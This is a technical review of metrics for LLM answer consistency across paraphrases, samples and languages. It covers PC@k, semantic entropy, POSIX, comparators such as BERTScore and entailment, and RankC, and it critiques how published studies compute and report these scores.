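The lowest possible PC@k depends on how many answers are available. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) applies the same formula to N runs of an identical prompt and gives its range as 1/N to 1. A score of 1/N requires every answer to be different. When a yes-or-no question is asked in five wordings, at least three answers must match, so the lowest possible score is 0.6 rather than 0.2. With k wordings and m possible answers, the minimum is k/m rounded up to a whole number and divided by k.

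Random guessing scores higher than the floor. A model that guessed yes or no at random for each of the five wordings would average 0.69, and one that guessed among four options would average 0.50. A Semantic Stability of 0.69 is therefore no better than chance on yes-or-no questions but well above it on four-option ones. With ten wordings, the average for yes-or-no guessing falls to 0.62. Its expected pairwise agreement is 50% for any number of wordings, so pairwise agreement is easier to compare between studies and to correct for chance.

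Entropy can make a model look more consistent than it is when there are only two labels. Faghih and colleagues divide entropy by log k, where k is the number of paraphrases. Two labels can't produce an entropy above log 2, so with eight paraphrases the highest possible score is log 2 / log 8, or one third. The 0.16 they report for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K looks low, but it is about half of that maximum.

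### Adding more wordings

Adding more wordings can lower strict accuracy but never raise it, and can raise any-wording accuracy but never lower it. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, its average accuracy stays at 90%, but its strict accuracy is 59% with five wordings, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. In practice the decline is slower because errors cluster on hard questions, but a strict accuracy score is still hard to interpret without knowing how many wordings were used.

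Lucky guesses also inflate any-wording accuracy. A model that guesses among four options has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five wordings and a 94% chance in ten. Luck may matter in open questions too, because a model that doesn't know Australia's capital will probably choose among Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra. Faghih and colleagues, who use any-wording accuracy to estimate what a model knows but can't always retrieve, argue however that chance plays little part in open questions because there are thousands of cities to choose from. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's strict accuracy was 25.0%, its accuracy on the original wording was 38.3% and its any-wording accuracy was 49.2%, and some of the gain from 38.3% to 49.2% may be luck.

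Researchers can make strict accuracy comparable by fixing the number of wordings. If a model is right in c of n wordings, the chance that it is right in all of m wordings drawn at random is

C(c, m) / C(n, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For Model B this gives 80% with one wording, then 60%, 40%, 20% and finally 0% with all five. A study with nine wordings per question could use this formula to report the value for five.

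The two accuracies can also be used to check published figures. When answers are labelled only right or wrong, any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy must equal the share of sets with mixed labels. Faghih and colleagues report GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K as 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another. Its any-wording accuracy was 96.5%, so a strict accuracy of 87.2% would mean that 9.3% of sets were mixed. But at least 10.6% must have been mixed, because the most common label covered 94.7% of wordings on average and the rarer label can cover at most half of a mixed set. A strict accuracy of 70.0% would mean that 26.5% were mixed, which fits the rates of mixed sets printed beside it, so 70.0% is probably right. The other models' strict accuracies also differ between tables on the two mathematics datasets, but they agree on SimpleQA and TruthfulQA.

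### Scores that use probabilities

All the scores so far need only the model's answers, so researchers can compute them for any model they can query. POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index, also needs the model's probabilities. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, start from the idea that rewording a prompt should hardly change how probable a given answer is. For N wordings x_1 to x_N and the model's answers y_1 to y_N, they define

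ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j (1/L_j) × | log( P(y_j | x_i) / P(y_j | x_j) ) |,

where L_j is the number of tokens in y_j. Each term takes the answer the model gave to one wording and measures how much its probability changes under another. Dividing by L_j keeps long answers from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all questions. It is 0 if no rewording changes any of these probabilities, and it has no upper limit.

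Chatterjee and colleagues want the index to rise when the answers are more numerous, more evenly spread or further apart in meaning, or when the model's confidence in the same answer varies. Because of the last condition, a model can give identical answers and still count as sensitive. Suppose Model C answers "Canberra" to two wordings of a question, with a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.45 after the other. If "Canberra" is a single token, ψ is log 2, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Model D gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4 after one wording, and the reverse after the other. Under greedy decoding Model D changes its answer, but its ψ is only 0.41.

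So POSIX can rank a model that changes its answer as less sensitive than one that doesn't. This makes some sense if the models sample their answers, since Model C would then give something other than Canberra more than half the time in response to the second wording. But under greedy decoding, POSIX is a poor guide to what users see.

To compute POSIX, researchers need the probability of each answer after every other wording of the question, including wordings to which the model answered something else. They can get these probabilities from models with public weights, but not from a commercial service that returns only the probabilities of the tokens it has just generated. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of wordings, so a question with an original wording and 20 variants needs 420.

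Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight small open models from the Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama-2-7b scored 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes to the template (the layout around the question). Adding one solved example to the prompt cut the paraphrase score to 0.035. The template score may be high partly because the layout affects how the model writes its answer. If one layout leads the model to write "A" and another leads it to write "(A)", the probabilities of those strings change even though the choice is the same.

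Some classification tests pick the most probable label from a fixed list, regardless of what the model would write. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that Llama 2, 3.1 and 3.2 models sometimes gave all the listed labels such low probabilities that the choice between them was close to random. Rewording the prompt can then change the chosen label, even though the model was very unlikely to write any of them.

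Some evidence suggests that the two kinds of score are related. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) derive an upper limit on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The limit correlates strongly with PromptSensiScore, although it is too loose to guarantee that a model is stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compares how combinations of input words influence the output under five templates. Across 50 open models, its index aligned well with the share of identical predictions, so this simpler measure may often be enough for ranking models.

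### Choosing a score

| What the researcher wants to know | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| How often do two people who word a question differently get the same answer? | Pairwise agreement |
| How dominant is the model's usual answer? | PC@k, with the number of possible answers |
| Does the benchmark's wording give the model's usual result? | Mismatch rate and both flip rates |
| How many questions can people ask in any wording and get the right answer? | Strict accuracy, for a fixed number of wordings |
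| Would asking in several wordings and taking a vote help? | Majority-vote accuracy, with any-wording accuracy as its upper limit |
| How much does accuracy on a multiple-choice question vary between wordings? | The average deviation behind XParaCon, which is easier to read than its logarithm |
| Does rewording change the model's confidence when the answer stays the same? | POSIX, if the probabilities are available |

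Pairwise agreement, PC@k and XParaCon need to be reported with accuracy, or a model that always refuses will rank first. If researchers publish every answer to every wording rather than only the totals, others can compute any score in the table except POSIX.

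## Comparing answers written in free text

All of these scores depend on knowing which answers are the same. String matching usually works for names, numbers and option letters, but is less reliable for sentences. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra" give the same answer in different words, so string matching can show almost no agreement even when the meaning is stable.

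Researchers compare free-text answers with a comparator, a program that takes two texts and returns a label or a score for how close their meanings are. Its mistakes affect the consistency score. If it labels two equivalent answers as different, the model looks inconsistent.

### The comparators and the pairs they get wrong

Word overlap is the simplest comparator. ROUGE-1, which comes from research on summaries, takes two texts and returns

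ROUGE-1 = 2 × words the texts share / total words in both texts.

Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, give the pair "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite", which have similar meanings but score 0 on word overlap because they share no words. Giving a high score to answers that contradict each other is a more dangerous mistake. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" differ by one word and score 0.92.

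Embedding similarity would probably handle the cats better. It is usually the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, u and v:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

A similarity score near 1 means that the texts have similar content. BERTScore, a variant, embeds each word in its context and matches it with the closest word in the other text. To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, researchers choose a cutoff score. A cutoff low enough to accept ordinary rewordings may also accept "Take 5 mg a day" and "Take 50 mg a day", which differ only in the number.

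Requiring entailment in both directions should separate the two doses, since neither instruction follows from the other, but it can be too strict. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes several answers to the question about Australia's capital that correctly named Canberra and then added invented details. Naming Canberra does not entail those details, so the comparator treated answers that agreed on the capital as different. Extracting the short answer from each response before comparing avoided the problem.

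Short answers are also hard to compare by entailment, because "Canberra" alone is not a statement and entails nothing. The usual remedy is to put the question in front of each answer. This worked badly in the same project, where the added text lowered the entailment probabilities even for nearly identical answers.

Two audits indicate how often entailment models make mistakes. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports 94% accuracy for clusters of short answers made with a large entailment model, DeBERTa-v2-XXLarge. Claude 4.5 checked the clusters, and people then reviewed its labels. Most of the errors were refusals that the model had separated because they were worded differently. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used a smaller entailment model and found that 8% of 200 merged pairs were clearly wrong.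 On two sets of short trivia questions, replacing exact matching with this model made every agreement-based method slightly worse at detecting errors. A careful string match may therefore still be better for very short answers.

An LLM judge can use the question to decide which differences between answers matter, but it doesn't always do so. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as the judge because its decisions agreed well with human raters' decisions. Yet when Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different in meaning. This is strictly correct because the year does not entail the date, but Farquhar and colleagues concede that the distinction probably didn't matter for this question.

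*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) relies on an LLM judge and cites an accuracy of about 94% for such judges. The figure appears to come from the DeBERTa audit, so it does not show how accurate LLM judges are.

### The first consistency score for generated text

Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, proposed what appears to be the first measure of paraphrase consistency for whole sentences. They kept Elazar and colleagues' pairwise agreement and replaced the string match with a comparator f:

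consistency = 1/(n(n − 1)) × Σ f(y_i, y_j), summed over all i ≠ j,

where y_1 to y_n are the answers to n wordings of a question.

Raj and colleagues tested their consistency measure on TruthfulQA. They used three automatic methods to produce 8,956 rewordings of its questions, ranked them with a paraphrase detector, and kept the top six for each question. They then removed by hand those that changed the question's meaning, which left 3,962 rewordings of 817 questions. Four small models from Meta's OPT family answered them, and GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) answered a sample of 100 questions.

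Three volunteers then labelled 903 pairs of answers as equivalent or not. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (chance-corrected agreement for more than two raters) of 0.84. The table gives each comparator's Spearman correlation with these labels and the consistency scores, out of 100, under greedy decoding. A Spearman correlation is 1 if two measures rank everything in the same order and 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

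| Comparator | Correlation with people (OPT-2.7B) | Score of OPT-2.7B | Score of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.70 | 27.4 | 42.5 |
| BERTScore | 0.54 | 90.3 | 92.3 |
| Paraphrase detector | 0.52 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.32 | 11.6 | 30.4 |
| Shared names of people, places and so on | 0.15 | 11.1 | 19.8 |
| Contradiction (lower is better) | −0.28 | 28.6 | 11.3 |

Entailment came closest to people's judgments. Contradiction did poorly, perhaps because two answers about different things don't contradict each other and don't agree either.

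Raj and colleagues recommend entailment and paraphrase detection over BERTScore, although BERTScore agreed with human judgments slightly better than the paraphrase detector did. Their main reason is that two texts can be similar and still inconsistent. BERTScore also differs little between models. Switching OPT-2.7B from greedy decoding to random sampling lowered its entailment score from 27.4 to 6.6, but its BERTScore only from 90.3 to 85.8.

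None of these scores is simply the percentage of answers that agree, because each score depends on the comparator. In the last column, the same GPT-3 answers score 42.5 with one comparator and 62.2 with another. A comparator that correlates highly with human judgments ranks the answers well, but it can still be consistently too strict or too lenient. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same comparator with the same settings.

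### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a set of answers is spread over different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues developed it to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary false claims that may change from one run to the next. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

The method has three steps:

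1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues usually took ten.
2. Compare each answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches none, it starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy over the clusters,

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c,

where p_c is the probability of cluster c. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the cluster. A discrete version, for models that don't reveal probabilities, uses the cluster's share of the answers and performed about as well.

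Suppose a model gives five answers to the question about Australia's capital. Three name Canberra in different words, one names Sydney and one names Melbourne. The clusters have 3, 1 and 1 members, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Entropy over meanings would be 0 if all five answers meant the same thing and ln 5, or 1.61, if they all had different meanings. Entropy over the exact strings would be 1.61 here, because the three ways of naming Canberra would count as three answers.

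Farquhar and colleagues tested the method by using it to predict which answers were wrong. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across five datasets and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning.

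### Variation over samples and over wordings

Farquhar and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the random seed. The entropy formula also works when the wording varies, but the results can be very different. If a model always answers "Canberra" to one wording and "Sydney" to another, its semantic entropy is 0 for each wording, but the entropy over one answer to each is ln 2, or about 0.69. Semantic entropy from a single prompt can't detect this inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method by rephrasing the input.

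In the 2023 study, Raj and colleagues collected answers to four rewordings of each TruthfulQA question and, separately, answers to the original wording at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the sampling is). All eight models' answers were less consistent across wordings than across temperatures. As measured by the paraphrase detector, text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, scored 53.9 across wordings and 82.1 across temperatures, and Llama 2-13B scored 20.7 and 23.6. The answers to the rewordings were also sampled at random, so the lower scores reflect both the rewording and the sampling. The size of the gap also depends on which temperatures they chose.

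Their entropy figures for text-davinci-003, 1.4 bits across wordings and 1.6 across temperatures, can't be compared directly, although they seem to show the opposite. The two figures have different maximums. The one across wordings comes from four answers, so it can't exceed 2 bits, while some models reached 3.2 bits across temperatures, which takes at least nine answers.

This entropy score had the highest correlation with human labels in their study, 0.83 for text-davinci-003, compared with 0.73 for entailment. However, before clustering, the method shortened each answer to a few words and used another language model as judge. These steps, rather than entropy itself, may explain the higher correlation.

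### Where semantic entropy fails

With few samples, the discrete version usually comes out too low because it misses rare meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrow a correction from ecologists, who estimate how many species they haven't seen from how many they have seen only once. If n answers form k clusters, f_1 of them with a single member, the estimated number of meanings is

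k × n / (n − f_1).

For the five answers above, this gives 3 × 5 / (5 − 2) = 5, so two more meanings may be missing from the sample. McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with another based on entailment probabilities and used the result to correct the entropy. In tests on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters, the correction more than halved every model's mean squared error on biomedical questions, with the entropy from 100 samples taken as the true value. A set of five paraphrases has the same weakness as a small sample of answers if it is meant to represent all the ways people might ask a question.

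McCabe and colleagues point out that clustering errors can make the final score too high, even though the formula tends to underestimate entropy. If a comparator splits equivalent answers into separate clusters, the entropy rises.

Semantic entropy is also 0 when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, so the method treats that answer as reliable, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) notes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, where models often repeat misconceptions with confidence. This result limits the method's use but doesn't contradict the claim of Farquhar and colleagues, who had excluded consistent errors from its scope.

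Newer models still have this problem. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven datasets. Depending on the dataset, 39% to 99% of the questions that drew false answers had all their sampled answers in one cluster. For GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62.

The comparison method may explain some of this, since Pawar and colleagues clustered answers by embedding similarity with a cutoff. For GPT-5.4's readings of handwritten cheques, the standard score had an AUROC of 0.50, while a score that used the same similarities without a cutoff reached 0.77. The answers evidently differed in ways that the clustering missed, and on cheques a small difference in the text can mean a different amount of money. With GPT-4.1-mini, the score without a cutoff reached only 0.58, so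 removing the cutoff does not solve the problem for every model.

### How far automatic scores depart from people's judgments

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that people should judge whether two answers mean the same, and that automatic scores should be tested against those judgments. They took 50 questions about short stories from the CoQA dataset and 50 real user requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. They divided these prompts among three open models, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, and collected ten responses to each prompt. Like semantic entropy, this method measures how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, not when it is reworded.

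The ten responses to each prompt form 45 pairs, or 4,500 in total. Wu and colleagues removed identical responses and repeated pairs, which left 2,938. (They also give this number as 756, but only 2,938 fits the number of ratings.) They had 2,976 people each rate five pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (completely equivalent), which produced 14,880 ratings, or about five per pair. They then dropped each pair's highest and lowest ratings and averaged the rest. Agreement among the remaining ratings was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.72), although dropping the extremes raises this figure.

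Over all pairs, the automatic measures had similar correlations with the ratings: 0.75 for the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), an embedding model from 2018, 0.74 and 0.73 for the word-overlap measures BLEU and ROUGE, and 0.71 for BERTScore. The results for USE varied widely between models and types of prompt:

| Model | Prompts | Average response length in tokens | Correlation of USE with people |
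|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | CoQA | 19 | 0.91 |
| Gemma | CoQA | 19 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | LMSYS | 37 | 0.68 |
| Llama | LMSYS | 46 | 0.70 |
| Mistral | CoQA | 49 | 0.53 |
| Mistral | LMSYS | 134 | 0.51 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the measures did worse on real requests, and suggest that researchers have concentrated too much on artificial datasets. The length of the answers seems to explain the result at least as well, since Mistral's long answers to the story questions also had a low correlation. Another possible cause is the number of identical responses. Wu and colleagues seem to have computed the correlations over all 4,500 pairs, including identical texts, which are easy for any measure to score. Identical or repeated pairs made up 48% of Gemma's total and 44% of Llama's, but only 11% of Mistral's.

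This may also help explain why ROUGE did much better here than in Raj and colleagues' first study, where its correlation with human judgments was 0.32. The volunteers in that study decided whether two answers were equivalent, while Wu and colleagues' participants rated how similar they were. Wu and colleagues' instructions gave "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" as an example of a pair that should be rated 2, because the sentences share some details. A test of semantic reliability should give such a pair no credit.

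Wu and colleagues then calculated a consistency score for each response, defined as its average similarity to the other nine. USE was again the best automatic measure, with a correlation of about 0.8 with human scores. For single prompts, however, USE and human scores could differ widely. People gave Mistral's recipes for "a unique dessert" a consistency of 0.30, compared with 0.63 from USE, perhaps because all recipes resemble one another. For Llama's texts about introversion, the human score was 0.77 and the USE score 0.51.

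Wu and colleagues' alternative uses logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates the probability of each next token, instead of comparing responses. For every token, they computed the probability, the negative log probability, the entropy over possible tokens and a ratio based on the four highest logits. They took the mean, minimum, maximum and sum of each measure over the response, which gives 16 numbers, and fitted a weighted combination of these to the human ratings.

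The combination reached a correlation of 0.82, about the same as USE, from a single response. It scored 1,000 responses in 0.0044 seconds, compared with 23 seconds for USE. But USE had no training on these ratings, while the combination learned from 90% of the responses and was tested on the rest. If responses to the same prompt fell into both groups, the test was easier than one on new prompts would be. Like POSIX, the method needs data that many commercial services don't provide.

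Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should use human ratings more often. This conclusion is well supported for the measures they tested, but those did not include a recent LLM judge, so the study can't show whether human ratings are still needed when a strong judge is available.

### Long answers

A long answer makes many claims, and two answers can differ because one leaves something out. Suppose one list of a drug's side effects contains nausea, headache and liver damage, and another contains only nausea and headache. The lists don't contradict each other, so a test for contradiction misses the omission. A test for entailment in both directions fails, because the shorter list doesn't imply the longer one, but it would also fail if the missing item were trivial.

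Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 for short biographies of 21 people. One version of a biography might describe the person's family and another their profession, so comparing whole passages would mostly measure the choice of topic. They instead had GPT-4 split the biographies into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim could answer. It then answered every question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over each claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. Most errors came from poorly targeted questions.

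For these claims they also relaxed the test of equivalence, counting two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This test groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but the result can depend on the order of the answers. "1998" is also compatible with "5 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". If "1998" comes first, the other two answers join its cluster and the entropy is 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "5 May 1998" starts a second cluster.

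Researchers could measure paraphrase consistency in long answers by checking each claim in one answer against the whole of the other, then doing the reverse. If one answer makes eight claims and the other supports five, contradicts one and omits two, those three counts are more informative than a single similarity score. The choice of comparator matters here too. In tests with long answers from Gemini-3-Flash, *SeSE* (2025) found that BERTScore and the entailment model DeBERTa were poor at matching short claims to long texts, and that GPT-5 was hardly better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Long answers in different languages would also need to be compared claim by claim, with translation as a further source of error.

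How much an omission should count depends on the request. A biography can leave out a person's hobbies and still be reliable. But if a model mentions liver damage under one wording of a question about side effects and not under another, a person who uses the second wording doesn't get the warning.

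## Measuring consistency across languages

Cross-lingual consistency is harder to score than paraphrase consistency. The answers may be in different languages, so "Berlin" and "Berlino" have to count as equal. Most models also answer questions more accurately in English than in other languages, which limits how often their answers can agree.

### Comparing ranked lists of answers

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, give a model the same question and the same list of possible answers in two languages. The model's probabilities put each list in order, and a score called RankC compares the two orders. For each j, it takes the share of candidates that the top j places have in common:

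P@j = candidates in both top-j lists / j.

For a question with N candidates, the consistency is a weighted average of these shares,

consistency = Σ_j w_j × P@j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k),

and RankC is the mean over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so the top of the list counts most.

In Qi and colleagues' example, a model has to name the original language of the film *The Godfather*. When asked in English, it ranks Italian first, English second and Russian third, but it swaps English and Russian when asked in Spanish.

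| j | Top j in English | Top j in Spanish | P@j | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian | Italian | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Italian, English | Italian, Russian | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| 3 | All three | All three | 1 | 0.09 |

The consistency is 0.67 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.88. The film is in English, so the model's first choice is wrong in both languages, but this doesn't lower the score because RankC measures only agreement.

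Qi and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 or earlier on 6,792 questions in 17 languages. Averaged over all language pairs, RankC was 32.3% for mT5-large, 28.5% for LLaMA-7B and 25.2% for BLOOM-3B. With ten candidate answers, about the average in this dataset, two random rankings would score 16%. A question scores at least 79% if the top answers in the two languages match and at most 37% if they differ. BLOOM-3B's top answers therefore matched on no more than about a third of the questions.

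Qi and colleagues call a language pair highly consistent if it scores about 63%, which they describe as the score when all the top answers match. They get this figure by counting only the first weight, but a matching top answer also raises P@2, P@3 and so on. A pair could score 63% even if its top answers differed on more than half of the questions. The percentage of questions with matching top answers would be easier to understand.

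In their results, average RankC stayed within two points of average accuracy for every model, and both measures ranked the nine models in the same order, although they describe RankC as independent of accuracy because its formula never uses the correct answer. Six of the nine models belong to the BLOOM family, so this is weaker evidence of a link than nine unrelated models would give. Still, a model that gets more facts right in two languages will tend to give matching answers more often. RankC does add information about individual language pairs. It identified seven highly consistent pairs that an older score, based only on correct answers, had rated low because the model got few facts right in one of the languages.

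### How many known facts carry over

If a model knows a fact in one language, how likely is it to know the same fact in another? Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, measure this directly. They count a fact as known if the model correctly completes a sentence such as "Bach was born in the city of". If K_1 and K_2 are the sets of facts it knows in two languages, then

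P(known in 2 | known in 1) = |K_1 ∩ K_2| / |K_1|.

A model's accuracy in each language limits this score to a narrow range. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 facts in English and 60 in Hindi. At most, it knows 60 of the 90 English facts in Hindi too, which gives a score of 67%. Because it misses only 10 facts in English, it must know at least 50 of the 60 Hindi facts in English too, so the score can't fall below 56%.

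| | Smallest possible overlap | Overlap if the two are unrelated | Largest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known in both languages | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| English facts also known in Hindi | 56% | 60% | 67% |
| Hindi facts also known in English | 83% | 90% | 100% |
| Questions right in both or wrong in both | 50% | 58% | 70% |

The score from English to Hindi must lie between 56% and 67%, so a result of 66% means the overlap is almost as large as it can be. A reader who sees only the score might conclude that a third of the knowledge fails to transfer because the two languages are poorly connected, so the score should be reported with the accuracy in both languages.

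The same arithmetic applies to one of Ifergan and colleagues' findings. When a model knew a fact in a language written in Cyrillic script, such as Russian, it knew the fact in a Latin-script language 40% to 60% of the time. In the opposite direction, the figure was 10% to 20%. The researchers suggest that knowledge transfers more easily from Cyrillic to Latin languages. But under the formula, the ratio of the first score to the second always equals the ratio of the model's accuracy in Latin-script languages to its accuracy in Cyrillic ones, whatever happens inside the model. The asymmetry may show only that the models knew several times as many facts in Latin-script languages.

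Their dataset contains about 35,000 facts in 13 languages, and they tested models with 7 billion parameters, including BLOOM, Qwen, Llama 2 and Mistral. On average, four of these models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. Sharing facts perfectly between languages would therefore raise accuracy in the best language by about half. The abstract reports an increase of up to 150%, probably because 42.5 is about 150% of 27.6. Even an increase of half may be too high an estimate, because lucky guesses inflate the 42.5%, as they do any-wording accuracy.

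### Whether matching answers come from shared knowledge

A model may give the same answer in two languages because it stores the fact once, or because it learned the fact separately in each. To find out which, researchers edit the model's weights to change its answer in one language, then check whether its answer changes in others.

Qi and colleagues edited BLOOM-3B in English to make it output Microsoft as Steve Jobs's former employer. They then compared how strongly it favoured Microsoft over Apple in other languages. Microsoft's share was 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, which both had high RankC scores with English. In Hungarian and Greek, which had low scores, it was 0.19 and 0.09. The pattern was the same for three other false facts and for rewordings of two of the four. This suggests that RankC tracks shared knowledge, though four facts and four languages make a small test.

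Ifergan and colleagues edited 500 known facts in each language to make them false and required the model to produce the false answer itself. In BLOOM, 36% of known facts carried over between languages with different scripts, but only 8.4% of the edits did. The models may have learned many of their matching answers separately in each language. An edit could also fail to carry over because the editing method changes only part of what the model uses to recall the fact. Three editing methods gave similar results (correlation 0.87), so a quirk of one method is unlikely to be the cause.

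Both studies suggest that writing systems affect consistency. Edits spread most between languages with the same script. Across 53 languages, Qi and colleagues found that RankC correlated at about 0.7 with the share of word pieces that two languages have in common, but at only 0.28 to 0.40 with how closely the languages are related. Russian and Ukrainian are closely related and share many word pieces, but BLOOM-3B's answer to where David Cameron worked was London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian. Those two questions had few word pieces in common.

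### Translating long answers into English

None of these methods works for a long explanation, which has no list of candidates and no single correct ending. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Found in Translation*, compare such answers claim by claim:

1. Ask the model a question in English and in another language.
2. Translate the other answer into English with NLLB, a separate translation model.
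3. Split the translated answer into claims and find the share that the English answer supports. This is the precision, P.
4. Do the reverse, splitting the English answer and finding the share of its claims that the translated answer supports. This is the recall, R.

Their score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F = 2PR / (P + R).

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either is low. If an English answer makes 20 claims and a Hindi answer makes 5, of which 4 match, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.2 and their harmonic mean is 0.32. Without recall, a model could score well by saying very little. When asked about Mendel's laws of inheritance, Llama-3 8B wrote 365 words in English. Its Hindi answer, 85 words in translation, left out most of that content and contradicted some of the rest.

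Gupta and colleagues used 150 questions on subjects such as chemistry and African history, and compared English with 30 other languages. They tested 12 models, including these:

| Model | All 30 languages | Latin script | Indic scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
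| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Two English answers to the same question wouldn't make exactly the same claims, so a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that GPT-4o loses a third of its information outside English. The main results include no pair of English answers for comparison. The score also treats an omission and a contradiction alike, although a contradiction is usually worse.

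Translation lowers the scores too. To check by how much, Gupta and colleagues translated English answers into ten languages and back, then compared them with the originals. The content should have been identical, but the scores ranged from 0.86 for Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 for Russian and Spanish. They regard this as evidence that the method is robust, and it is robust enough for a gap as large as Aya's between Latin and Indic scripts. But GPT-4o's gap is only 0.11, and the three Indian languages scored about 0.04 lower on average in the check than French, Spanish and Czech, so translation may account for part of that gap.

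This check also differs from the real test. It is too harsh because it uses two translations, while testing an answer takes only one. But it is also easier in one respect, because the translator works from clean text that it wrote itself, while a weak model's Hindi may be clumsy or ambiguous. A translator can hide a fault by turning a confused sentence into fluent English, or create one by dropping a "not". Native speakers rated how well real translated answers kept their information, and the average was 4.26 out of 5. That is high, but it could hide a few serious errors.

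### Letting the model translate its own questions

In Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, the tested model is also the translator. If a model has itself written the German version of a question, it should treat the two versions as equivalent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the model's answers to the original questions.
2. Have the same model translate the questions.
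3. Collect its answers to the translations in separate requests.
4. Calculate the share of questions on which the two answers mean the same.

A March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 was tested in English, German and Chinese. When asked whether two sentences have the same meaning, its answers agreed on 70% to 86% of the items, depending on which languages were compared. Since the only options were yes and no, fairly high agreement could arise by chance. In an entailment task with three options, agreement was between 63% and 74%.

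A longer study, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and translated from English into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. It added simple factual questions and two reference points. The first is the ceiling that accuracy imposes when wrong answers can also agree,

maximum consistency = 1 − |accuracy in language 1 − accuracy in language 2|.

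A model that is 80% accurate in one language and 60% accurate in another can give the same answer in both on at most 80% of the questions. GPT-3.5's consistency was below the maximum allowed by its accuracies in every comparison that Ohmer and colleagues report.

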